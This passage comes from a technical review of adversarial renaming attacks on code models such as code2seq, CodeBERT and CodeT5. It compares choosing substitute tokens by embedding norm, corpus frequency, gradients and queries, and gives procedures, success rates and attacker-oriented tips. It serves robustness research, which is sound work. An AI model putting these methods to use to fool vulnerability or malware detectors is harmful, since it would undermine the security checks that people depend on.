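| Bernas and colleagues | Input rows of transformers | Frequent tokens move less late in training; norm not measured |

### What weight decay does to tokens that never occur

In code2seq, a row without updates stays near its random starting point. Many language models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. The usual optimizer, AdamW, multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the current learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds the update from the gradient. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input row gets no gradient and only the shrinking remains. After T steps its norm is

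‖e_T‖ = ‖e_0‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

Since 1 − x is close to exp(−x) for small x, the product is about exp(−Σηλ), where the sum runs over all steps.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, applied this formula to OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. The model trained for about 1.22 million steps with λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. At the peak rate, each step shrinks an unused row by 0.004%. The sum would be about 49 if the rate had stayed at its peak, but the schedule lowers the rate during training, and Liu and colleagues put the sum at 26 to 27. A sum of 26.3 gives a factor of exp(−26.3), or about 3.8 × 10⁻¹², so a row that began with a norm near 1 should end with a norm of a few times 10⁻¹².

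The OLMoE input table has 251 rows with norms below 10⁻⁶, and 250 of them have norms between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². The standard deviation of these 250 norms is 1.59% of their mean, close to the 1.56% expected for random starting vectors of this dimension. These rows appear to be their starting vectors, all shrunk by the same factor.

None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. By itself, this is weak evidence that they were absent from training, because the sample is less than a ten-thousandth of the 5.13 trillion tokens the model processed. A token could occur some 40,000 times in training and still be missing from a random sample of that size. The tight cluster of norms is much stronger evidence, because rows updated thousands of times would be unlikely to all end up at the value predicted for rows that were never updated.

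Liu and colleagues also tested the formula in small models they trained themselves, with 500 tokens that never appeared in the training data. After 3,000 steps with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, the formula predicts that unused rows keep 40.7% of their length, and the measured shrinkage agreed to five significant digits. The rows kept a normal length when the input and output tables were tied or when the embeddings had no weight decay.

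Tying the input and output embeddings prevents the shrinkage because every training step updates the output row of every token. The model assigns a probability to the whole vocabulary when it predicts the next token, so even a token that never occurs gets a gradient that lowers its probability. In a tied model that gradient also changes the input row, since the two tables are shared, but in an untied model it changes only the output row, and the tables diverge. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input rows and found that 92% had output rows with at least 0.3 times the median norm. An attacker who ranked tokens by output norm would therefore miss most of these tokens.

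### How common near-zero rows are

Liu and colleagues then searched 291 Hugging Face repositories of openly available language models for input rows with a norm below 10⁻⁶. Most of the repositories were among the 500 most-downloaded for text generation in October 2026, and the researchers added base versions of major models and some less common architectures.

Some rows of an embedding table don't correspond to a usable token. For example, developers often pad the vocabulary to a round size, and no text produces the extra tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore converted each suspicious token into text and ran the tokenizer on it, both alone and inside eight short templates. They counted a token as reachable only if the tokenizer returned the same token. An attacker who can only enter text should run the same test on each candidate token.

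| Type of model | Repositories | With reachable near-zero tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings | 101 | 0 (0%) |
| Untied embeddings | 190 | 67 (35.3%) |
| – transformers | 152 | 47 (30.9%) |
| – gated and hybrid models | 38 | 20 (52.6%) |

Gated models, such as Mamba, carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token, and hybrids combine this with attention. The percentages describe repositories, not independently trained models. Fine-tuned versions inherit the near-zero rows of the model they started from, so Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each appear several times through their derivatives. This repetition can't easily explain the difference between tied and untied models, since none of the 101 tied repositories had a reachable near-zero token. The OLMo 2 models in the survey also have no such tokens, even though they are untied, and their developers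 had excluded embeddings from weight decay.

Near-zero tokens made up between 0.001% and 0.25% of the vocabulary in the 20 affected gated and hybrid models. At the median of 0.04%, a random-token control would draw one about once in 2,500 tries. A list of the longest vectors can't include them because they have the smallest norms.

Unused tokens make the relation between frequency and norm look stronger than it is. In OLMoE, every token that occurred in the 364-million-token sample had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60, while the unused rows had norms more than ten orders of magnitude smaller. A correlation across the whole vocabulary may mainly reflect this gap. A frequency list contains only tokens that occurred, so the relevant curve is the one fitted to those tokens.

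### What a near-zero row does to a transformer

Normalization can't restore these rows to a normal length, because the constant ε, which is negligible for ordinary vectors, dominates the divisor. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the divisor in RMSNorm never falls below 0.001, so, ignoring the learned weights, normalization can make a vector at most a thousand times as long. A row with norm 3 × 10⁻¹² therefore enters the first layer as practically zero.

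If a near-zero token has earlier tokens before it, a transformer's first attention layer brings its position back to a normal size by adding a weighted average of normal-sized vectors computed from those tokens. Liu and colleagues took a token in the middle of a text and shrank its vector from norm 1 to 10⁻³⁰ in Llama-3.1-8B. As the vector shrank, the largest entry of its gradient stayed between 56 and 98. The first token in a text has no earlier tokens to average, and in transformers with RMSNorm and no bias terms, its gradient grows in inverse proportion to its norm. Starting every text with a marker avoids this, because the near-zero token is then never first.

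In many gated models, the gradient grows by more than 30 orders of magnitude even in the middle of a text, because a near-zero token also blocks the model's access to its summary of earlier text. The resulting overflow can cancel whole training updates. This affects people who continue training such a model, but not those who only run it.

These experiments measured gradients, not changes in predictions, so they don't show how much a near-zero substitute affects the output. The mechanism suggests that in a transformer the substitute should act much like a blank, because the model gets almost no information about which token is there and relies on the context instead. The output may still change because the original word is gone. But all 250 of the OLMoE tokens in the cluster should have nearly the same effect, so neither count nor norm could usefully rank them. This reasoning doesn't cover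 whether rare tokens can make a language model malfunction in other ways.

### Plotting frequency against norm

Before using frequency in place of norm, or the reverse, one should plot the two against each other for the model at hand. Given an array `counts` with one entry per row of the input table, this takes a few lines:

```python
seen = counts > 0
plt.scatter(np.log10(counts[seen]), norms[seen], s=2)
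plt.xlabel("log10 frequency")
plt.ylabel("embedding norm")
```

The plot leaves out tokens with a count of zero, which are worth examining separately because of weight decay. A single correlation coefficient cannot replace the plot because it can miss a clear pattern. For example, if five tokens in order of frequency have norms 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation between frequency rank and norm is zero, even though the norms rise and then fall. The code2seq curve has a similar bend.

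Counting the tokens that the two candidate lists share also helps. In the Java-small model, random lists of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens would have about 25 in common, so an overlap of several hundred would show that the frequency list includes many of the tokens with long vectors. If norm falls as frequency rises over the range the candidates come from, a frequency list will select tokens with shorter vectors, the opposite of what a norm list would select.

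Drawing this plot requires the norms, so anyone who can draw it doesn't need frequency to estimate them. For a closed model, the best available check is to draw the plot for an open model with the same architecture, the same choice between tied and untied embedding tables, and the same treatment of embeddings in weight decay. If these details of the closed model are unknown, a frequency list is still worth testing as a score in its own right, but we have no basis for calling it an estimate of the norm.

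## Testing both scores on code2seq

STRATA appears to be the only study that tested both norm and frequency on the same models. Springer and colleagues attacked four code2seq models, three trained on Java-small, Java-med and Java-large respectively, and the fourth on Python150k, a collection of 150,000 Python examples. They also ran the attack with random tokens, so readers can calculate how much each score adds over random choice.

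### Procedure

For each test method, the attack takes four steps:

1. Pick one of the method's local variables at random.
2. Draw a substitute token at random from the whole vocabulary, from the top n tokens by norm, or from the top n by frequency.
3. Turn the token into a new variable name.
4. Rename the variable, provided that the new name doesn't conflict with another one.

The new name is a single token, five tokens drawn separately from the same list (5-diff), or one token repeated five times (5-same). Three lists and three forms give nine attacks per model.

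The attack tries only one name per method, so the results measure the average effect of the tokens on a list. An attacker who could try many names on each method would do more damage.

All three Java models were tested on the roughly 40,000 methods in the Java-small test set that have a local variable. These methods are harder than average. The Java-small model had an F1 of 0.425 on the full test set of about 57,000 methods, close to the 0.430 that Alon and colleagues reported, but only 0.369 on the methods with a local variable.

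The Python test set has 50,000 examples. In Python, the body of a function doesn't always reveal whether a variable is local, so the attack treats every variable as local. If it renames a global constant such as `LIMIT` inside a function that uses it, the program breaks. Some of the Python substitutions may therefore be invalid.

### F1 after each attack

The "Random" column is the random-token control.

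| Model | Form of name | No attack | Random | Norm list | Frequency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | single | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.372 |
| | 5-diff | | 0.350 | 0.263 | 0.284 |
| | 5-same | | 0.310 | 0.214 | 0.231 |
| Java-med | single | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| | 5-diff | | 0.531 | 0.416 | 0.385 |
| | 5-same | | 0.492 | 0.375 | 0.345 |
| Java-large | single | 0.608 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.548 |
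| | 5-diff | | 0.547 | 0.396 | 0.427 |
| | 5-same | | 0.488 | 0.360 | 0.388 |
| Python150k | single | 0.313 | 0.274 | 0.249 | 0.256 |
| | 5-diff | | 0.250 | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| | 5-same | | 0.209 | 0.153 | 0.172 |

The 5-same attack was the strongest with every list. The norm list did slightly better than the frequency list on three of the models, for every form of the name. Java-med is the exception, but its figures are probably in the wrong columns, as explained below.

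### How much of the drop is due to the score

On Java-small, the 5-same attack with the norm list lowered F1 from 0.369 to 0.214, a drop of 0.155. But random tokens in the same form had already lowered it to 0.310. We can split the drop into the part that random tokens cause and the part that the list adds:

0.369 − 0.214 = (0.369 − 0.310) + (0.310 − 0.214) = 0.059 + 0.096

Attributing the whole drop to the norm overstates the norm's contribution by about 60%. The table gives the same split for all four models, using the 5-same results.

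| Model | Drop with random tokens | Added by norm list | Added by frequency list | Random share of the norm attack's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 38% |
| Java-med | 0.072 | 0.117 | 0.147 | 38% |
| Java-large | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.100 | 48% |
| Python150k | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 65% |

Both lists beat the control on every model, so tokens chosen by either score have more impact than random ones in this form of attack. Excluding Java-med, the frequency list added 66% to 82% as much as the norm list, a good result for a score that can be computed without access to the model's parameters.

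In Python, random tokens caused almost two thirds of the drop, possibly because the attack also renames variables that aren't local. The name of a global constant or an imported module may reveal more about a function than the name of a loop counter, so removing it would do more damage whatever replaces it.

Part of what the lists add may come from avoiding the nine tenths of the Java-small vocabulary that training barely changed. A rough calculation suggests that even these tokens do harm when repeated. No length of norm list brought F1 below 0.214, so suppose that the trained tenth of the vocabulary gives an F1 of at least that. For the control to average 0.310, the other nine tenths must then average at most

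(0.310 − 0.1 × 0.214) / 0.9 ≈ 0.321

This is about 0.05 below the F1 without an attack. The calculation is approximate because code2seq's F1 is computed from precision and recall over the whole test set, not averaged over methods. But it suggests that five copies of a nearly random vector can spoil a prediction even if the model has learned no meaning for the token.

### Repetition matters more than selection

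With single tokens, the scores made little difference. On Java-small, the norm list lowered F1 by 0.007, while the frequency list raised it by 0.003 and random tokens raised it by 0.012. On Java-large, random tokens lowered F1 more than either list did. The largest gain over the control was 0.035, on Java-med.

Springer and colleagues take the rise in F1 on Java-small as a sign that this model relies less on variable names than the models trained on more data. The control supports this, since a single random token lowered F1 by 0.016 for the Java-med model and by 0.072 for the Java-large model. Another possible explanation is that names in the test methods sometimes lead the Java-small model to a wrong prediction. It was trained on only a few projects, and a name associated with the right answer in those projects may be associated with a wrong one elsewhere. Replacing such a name with a token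 that means almost nothing would then help.

We can separate the effects of selection and repetition by starting from a single random token and changing one thing at a time. The table shows how much F1 falls from that starting point.

| Model | Norm list, single | Random, 5-same | Sum of the two | Norm list, 5-same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| Java-med | 0.035 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.173 |
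| Java-large | −0.006 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.176 |
| Python150k | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

On all four models, repeating a random token lowered F1 more than using a single token chosen by norm. Repeating a token chosen by norm lowered F1 by more than the sum of the two separate effects, and on Java-large the drop was about four times that sum.

The 5-diff results help explain this, because joining five different tokens lengthens the vector less than repeating one does. With tokens from the norm list, going from single to 5-diff lowered F1 by 0.099 on Java-small, and going from 5-diff to 5-same lowered it by only another 0.049. With random tokens, which mostly have shorter vectors, the first step lowered F1 by 0.031 and the second by 0.040. The pattern is the same for the other two Java models, and if anything stronger.

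So lengthening the name's vector seems to do little at first, then a lot, and then less again. This would be expected if a prediction changes only once the vector is long enough, and if the tanh in code2seq limits the effect of further length. A single token from the norm list is often too weak to change the prediction, and so are several random tokens, but several tokens from the norm list are strong enough. The 5-diff attack also has five chances to draw an especially harmful token, and the experiments don't separate this advantage from the effect of length.

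A robustness test must therefore use the same form of name in the control as in the attack. If the control used single random tokens and the attack used 5-same names from a norm list, the measured effect of the norm would include the effect of repetition.

### How often the prediction changed

For the Java-large model, Springer and colleagues also report the share of predictions that changed, which F1 doesn't measure. The 5-same attack changed 77.3% of predictions with random tokens, 86.3% with the norm list and 84.5% with the frequency list. Random tokens are about 90% as effective as the norm list by this measure and about half as effective by F1.

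The two measures differ because a changed prediction isn't necessarily a worse one. Suppose the true name is `computeProduct` and the prediction changes from `product` to `getProduct`. That counts as a change, but F1 for the method falls from 0.67 to 0.5. F1 can't fall for methods that already scored 0. Random tokens changed more than three quarters of the predictions but lowered F1 by only a fifth.

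The lists therefore do their damage mainly by making the changed predictions worse, rather than by changing more predictions. A likely reason is that tokens on the lists often appear in the predicted name in place of correct tokens, which is what the targeted attacks aim for.

### Targeted attacks

The targeted attack renames a variable to the target token repeated five times, and succeeds if the predicted method name contains that token. The table shows the success rates for targets drawn from each list.

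| Model | Random targets | Targets from norm list | Targets from frequency list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 2.1% | 58.7% | 52.8% |
| Java-med | 1.4% | 43.8% | 39.1% |
| Java-large | 3.9% | 37.1% | 35.6% |

This works because programmers often use the same words in a method's name and in its variables, as in `computeProduct` and `product`. code2seq learns this pattern, and the attack exploits it.

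Targets that the model would have predicted anyway can't explain the successes. A method name has about three tokens on average, so a target drawn at random from a list of 1,000 has only about a 0.3% chance of being in the prediction without an attack.

The gap between the lists and the random targets is much larger here than in the untargeted attacks, but the comparison is less fair because code2seq can't output many of the random targets. If Springer and colleagues kept the published code's default limit of 27,000 output tokens, at most 15% of the tokens in the Java-large input vocabulary could appear in a prediction. The random success rate of 3.9% over all targets would then be at least 26% over the possible targets. The norm list would still be ahead at 37.1%, but by a factor of less than 1.5 instead of more than nine. For Java-med, the same calculation raises the random rate from 1.4%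 to about 9%, still far below 43.8%. A better control would draw random targets from the output vocabulary.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker uses the score to choose the substitute. In a targeted attack, the substitute is always the target itself, so the attacker uses the score only to choose which targets to try. If the attacker wants the model to predict `delete`, neither list helps them find another word that would produce that prediction, but a high norm for `delete` is a reason to expect that it will work as the substitute.

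A token's norm is an uncertain guide to how well that individual token will work. Springer and colleagues picked 16 tokens with high norms and tried each as a target on the whole test set with the Java-large model. The average success rate was 43%, but `tournament` succeeded in 86.3% of methods, `redaction` in 70.5%, `concat` in 41.5%, `thursday` in 23.9% and `ixor` in 16.4%. Since all 16 tokens have high norms, something other than the norm must account for most of this fivefold difference.

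### How the list lengths were chosen

The attacker has to decide how many tokens to put on the list. Springer and colleagues tried a range of lengths with the 5-same attack and kept the one that gave the lowest F1.

| Model | Vocabulary | Best n by norm | Best n by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 71,766 | 1,000 (1.4%) | 1,800 (2.5%) |
| Java-med | 181,125 | 3,000 (1.7%) | 3,000 (1.7%) |
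| Java-large | 180,355 | 6,000 (3.3%) | 10,000 (5.5%) |
| Python150k | 80,336 | 1,600 (2.0%) | 1,600 (2.0%) |

They chose these lengths on the same test data they used for the final results. Picking the lowest of many slightly noisy measurements makes an attack look stronger than it is, but this bias is probably small. If the error in each F1 is about 0.002 and they tried 20 lengths, the lowest value would be about 0.004 too low, while the norm list beat the control by between 0.056 and 0.128.

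More importantly, the best length may differ for other code. Java-med and Java-large have vocabularies of almost the same size, but the best norm list for Java-large is twice as long. To find the best length for a new target, an attacker has to run the model on many methods whose true names are known, so the attack is no longer query-free. An attacker who can't do this could start with about 2% of the vocabulary, though four models are weak evidence for a rule.

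The tuning also favors 5-same, because the single and 5-diff attacks use the list lengths that worked best for 5-same. A different list might suit those two attacks better, so a much shorter one might have worked for single tokens despite their poor results.

The best lengths are also evidence of how well norm tracks impact. If tokens with longer vectors always had more impact, the best list would contain only the token with the longest vector, because each further token would lower the average. Suppose instead that the first four tokens in the ranking lower F1 by 0.10, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.04. The average drop is 0.10 for one token, 0.15 for two, 0.16 for three and 0.13 for four, so the best length is three. A best length of 1,000 means that the tokens near the end of the list lowered F1 about as much as the average token on it.

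Springer and colleagues describe a "tight correlation" between a token's norm and its impact, but their untargeted experiments compare whole lists of tokens and don't measure the impact of individual ones. The results support only the weaker claim that the tokens with the longest vectors have more impact as a group. They don't show that, within this group, the token at rank 10 has more impact than the one at rank 900.

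### Conflicting results for Java-med

Java-med is the only model on which frequency seems to beat norm. In the 5-same attack, F1 is 0.345 with frequency and 0.375 with norm. But Springer and colleagues report the same attack again in an experiment where they try every list on every Java model. The two results should agree when the list and the model come from the same collection.

| Model | Score | Main results | Second report |
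|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | norm | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| | frequency | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| Java-med | norm | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| | frequency | 0.345 | 0.377 |
| Java-large | norm | 0.360 | 0.358 |
| | frequency | 0.388 | 0.387 |

The two reports differ by at most 0.004 for Java-small and Java-large. For Java-med they differ by 0.026 and 0.032, and a different score is better in each report. Swapping the two Java-med figures in the main results reduces these differences to 0.004 and 0.002, similar to those for the other two datasets.

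The columns appear to have been swapped, and the error is more likely to be in the main results. Norm is ahead on the three other models and in the targeted attacks on Java-med. Frequency is ahead by a similar amount in the 5-diff results for Java-med, which would make sense if the figures for the two lists were swapped throughout. If they are swapped back, the norm list adds 0.147 to the drop and the frequency list adds 0.117, so frequency achieves 80% of what norm does, much as on the other Java models. But the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, so the swap remains a guess. Java-med isn't reliable evidence that frequency works better.

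### One test project and no repeated runs

The three Java models don't provide three independent tests. According to Alon and colleagues, all the test methods in Java-small come from a single project. If that project has unusual naming habits, they affect the results of all three models and the choice of list lengths. The Python results come from different code, and the norm list added only about half as much there as on the Java models.

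Springer and colleagues also give each F1 as a single number, without a range over repeated runs. The attack draws both the variable and the substitute at random, so another run would give a different result, but with 40,000 methods the difference should be small. If the scores of individual methods were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.002. The two reports agree closely for Java-small and Java-large, which is consistent with small variation between runs.

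Retraining the model would probably change more. A new random start would give the tokens different embeddings, so some would enter or leave the norm list. Norm's advantage over frequency is only 0.017 on Java-small, and it is hard to say whether it would persist without results from several trained models. Both lists have a much larger advantage over random tokens in the 5-same attack, which is less likely to disappear.

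### The strongest attack uses the least natural names

In one of the paper's examples, a method called `sum` adds up a list of integers in a variable called `total`. Renaming the variable to `answer` changes the model's predicted method name from `sum` to `getInt`. A programmer might well have written `answer`, so this weakness could matter in ordinary use.

The 5-same attack would use `answerAnswerAnswerAnswerAnswer`, which hardly any programmer would write. That matters little in an attack on, for example, a malware detector. But a defender could easily stop the attack by reducing repeated tokens in a name to one before the model processes the code. That would turn 5-same into the single attack, and with the norm list, F1 on Java-small would rise from 0.214 to 0.362.

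This defense wouldn't work against 5-diff, which repeats tokens only by chance. A name such as `tournamentFtpWeldMissionWind` also looks strange to a reader, but a program can't recognize it by such a simple rule. With the norm list, 5-diff caused 68% to 85% of the drop that 5-same caused, depending on the model.

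## Comparison with choosing by gradient or by querying the model

An attacker who can read a model's embedding table can usually also run the whole model and use its gradients to choose a substitute for a particular program. An attacker without access to the parameters can often try many names on the model and keep the most harmful one. Even if a norm or frequency list beats random tokens, it is worth using only if it is nearly as effective as these methods or saves enough computation to make up for the difference.

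### Scoring the vocabulary with a gradient

The first-order argument for the norm began with the product e · g, where e is a token's embedding and g is the gradient of the loss at the renamed variable. Gradient selection computes this product for every token in the table:

```python
g = occurrence_gradients.mean(axis=0)   # average over the variable's positions
scores = input_table @ g                # one score per token
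substitute = np.argmax(scores)
```

Yefet and colleagues introduced this method for code under the name DAMP. They represent the variable as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table selects the current name's row, as a lookup would, but the multiplication can be differentiated with respect to the vector. The loss's derivative with respect to a name's entry is that name's e · g, so one backward pass scores the whole vocabulary. In an untargeted attack, DAMP picks the name that should raise the loss most. In a targeted attack, it computes the loss as if the attacker's chosen output were correct and picks the name that should lower it most.

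These scores are reliable only for small changes, but a new name replaces the whole vector. DAMP therefore runs the model on the renamed program and, if the attack hasn't succeeded, computes a new gradient for that program. In the Java experiments, it followed the two best names at each of two steps, which allows up to six tries.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a simpler version. They put a placeholder token at every occurrence of the variable, average the gradients over these occurrences and take the top-scoring token after a single step. The chosen token therefore varies by program, while a norm list is the same for all programs.

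### How much the gradient adds

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on code2vec, a predecessor of code2seq that has one embedding for each whole identifier. DAMP changed 94% of the model's correct predictions of method names, while random names changed 66% with the same number of tries.

They also chose names by a form of class-relative frequency. For each method name and variable name, they computed the share of the variable name's occurrences that fall in methods with that method name. In untargeted attacks, names chosen this way changed only 46% of predictions, fewer than random names did. One possible reason is that a variable name occurring only once gets the maximum score for the method it occurs in, so the ranking favors rare names with poorly trained vectors.

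Counting did much better in targeted attacks, where it beat DAMP for four of the ten target names. For the target `run`, it succeeded on 59% of methods, compared with 48% for DAMP. So simple statistics can compete with gradients when they measure how a name relates to the desired output. Embedding norm and plain corpus frequency don't measure this.

The names DAMP finds are mostly specific to one program. Yefet and colleagues report a few exceptions, such as an unused variable `introsorter` that changed the prediction to `sort` in several methods. A list of names chosen by norm or frequency is not tailored to each program.

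Gradients also work on models that have no separate embedding for each name. Two of the C# models in the study build a name's vector from its characters, so an attacker can't rank names by reading norms from a table. On one of these models, DAMP changed 42% of correct predictions, compared with 4% for random character changes.

### Trying names on the model

Query-based attacks run the model on each candidate token and keep the one that worsens the model's prediction most. Trying the whole vocabulary would take too many queries, so these attacks first have to narrow down the candidates.

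In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2023) first look for vulnerable positions by masking one token at a time and measuring how far the target model's scores for the correct output fall. At each one, they take the 50 most likely replacements according to CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code. They discard replacements of the wrong kind, such as a keyword in place of an identifier, and try the rest on the target model.

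*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a large pool of variable names found in real code. An encoder that doesn't depend on the target model gives each name a vector. When a new name lowers the target model's confidence in the correct answer, the attack records the step from the old vector to the new one. It then adds a running average of these steps to the current vector and tries the 60 names nearest to the result. The average step guides the search much as a gradient would, but the attacker estimates it from queries.

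*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Strike, an attack that changes both a program's structure and its identifiers. First, a language model inserts dead code, rewrites loops and conditions, and reorders independent statements. If the target model's prediction doesn't change, Strike renames identifiers. It samples 256 programs from public code, keeps the 32 least similar to the program under attack, and collects the names in them. For each identifier in the program under attack, it keeps the 30 most similar collected names. At each step, it tries all remaining renamings and applies the most harmful one.

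The table gives a strong result for each attack.

| Attack | Candidates | Task and target model | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Reddy | 50 per position, before filtering | Repairing Java code, GraphCodeBERT | 99.5% | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 per round | Vulnerability detection, CodeT5 | 89.5% | 344 |
| Duan and colleagues | 30 per identifier | Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 98.9% | 1,505 |

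These success rates aren't comparable. Jha and Reddy count an attack as successful if the quality of the output falls by a set amount. In the experiment in the table, the average quality score of the repairs fell only from 62 to 52 out of 100. Their attack may also add or remove an operator, as a typo would, so the changed program may behave differently.

Both vulnerability detectors were weak. The one Duan and colleagues attacked was right on 64% of test programs, when guessing would be right on about half. Many of its correct predictions were probably made by a narrow margin, so a small change could flip them. Strike succeeded on only 42% of inputs against a CodeBERT model that was 96% accurate at detecting duplicate code. Zhang and colleagues had a 40% success rate against a CodeT5 model that was 98% accurate at the same task.

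Renaming contributed more to Strike's success than the structural changes did. On CodeBERT, the average success rate over three tasks was 77% with both, 63% without the structural changes, and 29% without renaming. This suggests that the choice of names still matters a great deal in models newer than code2seq.

Even random candidates can work well given enough queries. Zhang and colleagues compared their guided search with MHM, an older attack that draws 1,500 candidate names at random from a fixed dictionary. Against the CodeT5 vulnerability detector, MHM succeeded on 86.5% of inputs, three percentage points less than the guided search, and both used 344 queries. On duplicate detection with GraphCodeBERT, MHM succeeded on 10% of inputs and the guided search on 41%, but the guided search used more than twice as many queries.

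None of these attacks narrows its candidates by norm or frequency. An attacker could draw candidates from a norm list and then query the model with them, which might save queries. But the attacks in the table also look for names that seem natural in the program. Zhang and colleagues require the new name to be close in length to the old one, which would rule out a token repeated five times.

### Norm and frequency lists against the gradient attack

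Springer and colleagues compared their lists with the gradient attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Both groups renamed one local variable per method and attacked code2seq models trained on Java-small.

| Choice of token | Form of name | F1 before | F1 after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one token | 0.414 | 0.389 | 0.025 |
| Norm list | one token, five times | 0.425 | 0.316 | 0.109 |
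| Frequency list | one token, five times | 0.425 | 0.328 | 0.097 |

The first version of the paper reported a larger drop for the norm list, from 0.369 to 0.214, because it left out methods without local variables, which the attack can't change. The revised version included them to make the comparison with the gradient attack fairer. About 70% of the test methods have a local variable, so the drop of 0.155 among these methods becomes 0.70 × 0.155 ≈ 0.109 over the whole test set, which matches the revised figure.

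The attack in the experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues also differs in that it replaces the variable's name with a single token from a vocabulary of 15,000. It never builds a name by repeating a token five times, which is what made the norm and frequency lists effective.

The 70% adjustment also puts Springer and colleagues' other Java-small results on the same scale as the gradient result. The table shows the approximate change in F1 over a full test set.

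| Form of name | Random tokens | Norm list | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.000 to +0.008 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| One token, five times | −0.041 | −0.109 | not tested |

A single token chosen by gradient lowered F1 about five times as much as a single token from the norm list. Five copies of a random token did more damage than one token chosen by gradient. The published comparison therefore shows only that repeated tokens chosen by norm do more damage than single tokens chosen by gradient, not that norm is a better way to choose tokens.

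The single-token comparison is rough too. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their model on a random sample of 150,000 methods and tested it on 20,000, with a vocabulary about a fifth the size. The norm list was tuned for repeated tokens, and a change of 0.005 is too small to support an exact ratio. A proper test would give the gradient attack five copies of its token as well. This would need no extra search because, to first order, repetition multiplies all the tokens' scores by five without changing their ranking.

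The gradient also seems to contain information that the norm lacks. High-norm tokens did no better than random ones on the BiLSTM that Springer and colleagues attacked. On the BiLSTM that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained, renaming a local variable to a random token lowered F1 by 0.003, while renaming it to a token chosen by gradient lowered F1 by 0.022.

Springer and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack on the same code2seq model. Gradient-based changes lowered its F1 from 0.363 to 0.243, and the paper's own attack lowered it to 0.212. Using one model removes the difference between models, but the gradient-based changes probably included more than renaming. They lowered F1 by 0.120, almost five times the drop from renaming alone, and the full attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues can also make other changes, such as inserting a print statement, which alone lowered F1 by 0.102 in their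 tests.

The two attacks seem to exploit different weaknesses. A model trained to resist the gradient-based changes fell only from 0.367 to 0.342 under them, but fell to 0.240 under the attack by Springer and colleagues. A robustness test that uses only one of the attacks could therefore miss a serious problem.

### The comparison with Rabin and Alipour

Rabin and Alipour (2020) tested how often code2seq changes its prediction after edits that don't change a program's behavior. According to Springer and colleagues, Rabin and Alipour's variable renaming changed 47.0% of the predictions of a model trained on Java-large, while random tokens repeated five times changed 77.3%, the norm list 86.3% and the frequency list 84.5%.

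Random repeated tokens account for 30 of the 39 percentage points between the norm list and the older attack. Choosing tokens by score adds another 7 to 9 points. The two groups also tested on different programs, which may explain some of the gap. Without a figure for single tokens on the same test set, we can't separate the effect of the programs from the effect of repetition.

### Access and running time

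| Method | Access to the target | Work for each program |
|---|---|---|
| Norm list | Embedding table | Draw a name |
| Frequency list | None, but needs a corpus and the tokenizer | Draw a name |
| Gradient | All parameters | At least one forward and one backward pass |
| Querying | Outputs, usually with probabilities | About 25 to 1,500 predictions in the results above |

The lists save the most time when there are many programs to attack. Springer and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a 24-core CPU to mark the local variables in their data, and then seconds to construct 20,000 attacked programs. The gradient attack took several hours on the same machine. The time for the lists doesn't include tuning their length.

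The gap should be smaller on a GPU. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who used GPUs for their experiments, report that the gradient step took 120 minutes on 200,000 transformed programs. At that rate, 20,000 programs would take about 12 minutes.

Their implementation may also be slower than necessary, because it uses one-hot vectors. A code2seq input has up to 2,000 token positions (200 paths, two ends each, five tokens per end). With a vocabulary of 15,000, the one-hot vectors for one program can have 30 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Computing the gradient with respect to the embeddings and multiplying it by the embedding table, as in the code above, gives the same scores with much less memory.

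DAMP's whole search takes a few seconds at most, so an attacker who has the parameters and only one program to attack has little reason to use a list. Querying takes a lot of computation on large test sets. At 344 queries per program, attacking 20,000 programs would require almost seven million predictions, while testing one name from a list on each program requires only 20,000.

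## Whether the chosen tokens also work on other code models

A candidate list consists of strings, so an attacker can make it on one model and use it on any other model that takes in code. How well it works there depends on how the two models differ:

- The target may have the same architecture but other training data, so that most listed tokens still have a row in its table but with a different vector.
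- A target with another architecture may use token vectors in a different way.
- Another tokenizer may split a listed token into pieces.
- The target may do another task. A token that helps to predict method names may mean nothing to a vulnerability detector.
- The target may be a hardened copy, meaning a version that has had further training on attacked programs.

Moving a token list from code2seq to a CodeBERT vulnerability detector changes the training data, architecture, tokenizer and task at once. The experiments with lists chosen by norm or frequency test much smaller changes.

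### Lists from other Java collections

Springer and colleagues tested the attack when the attacker's model and the target differ only in training data. The attacker trains a surrogate code2seq model on whatever Java code is available, finds the list lengths that work best on it, and uses those lists on the target. The researchers made a norm list and a frequency list from each of the three Java collections and used every list on all three models, always with a token repeated five times. The table shows F1 after each attack, with results in bold where the list came from the model's own training collection.

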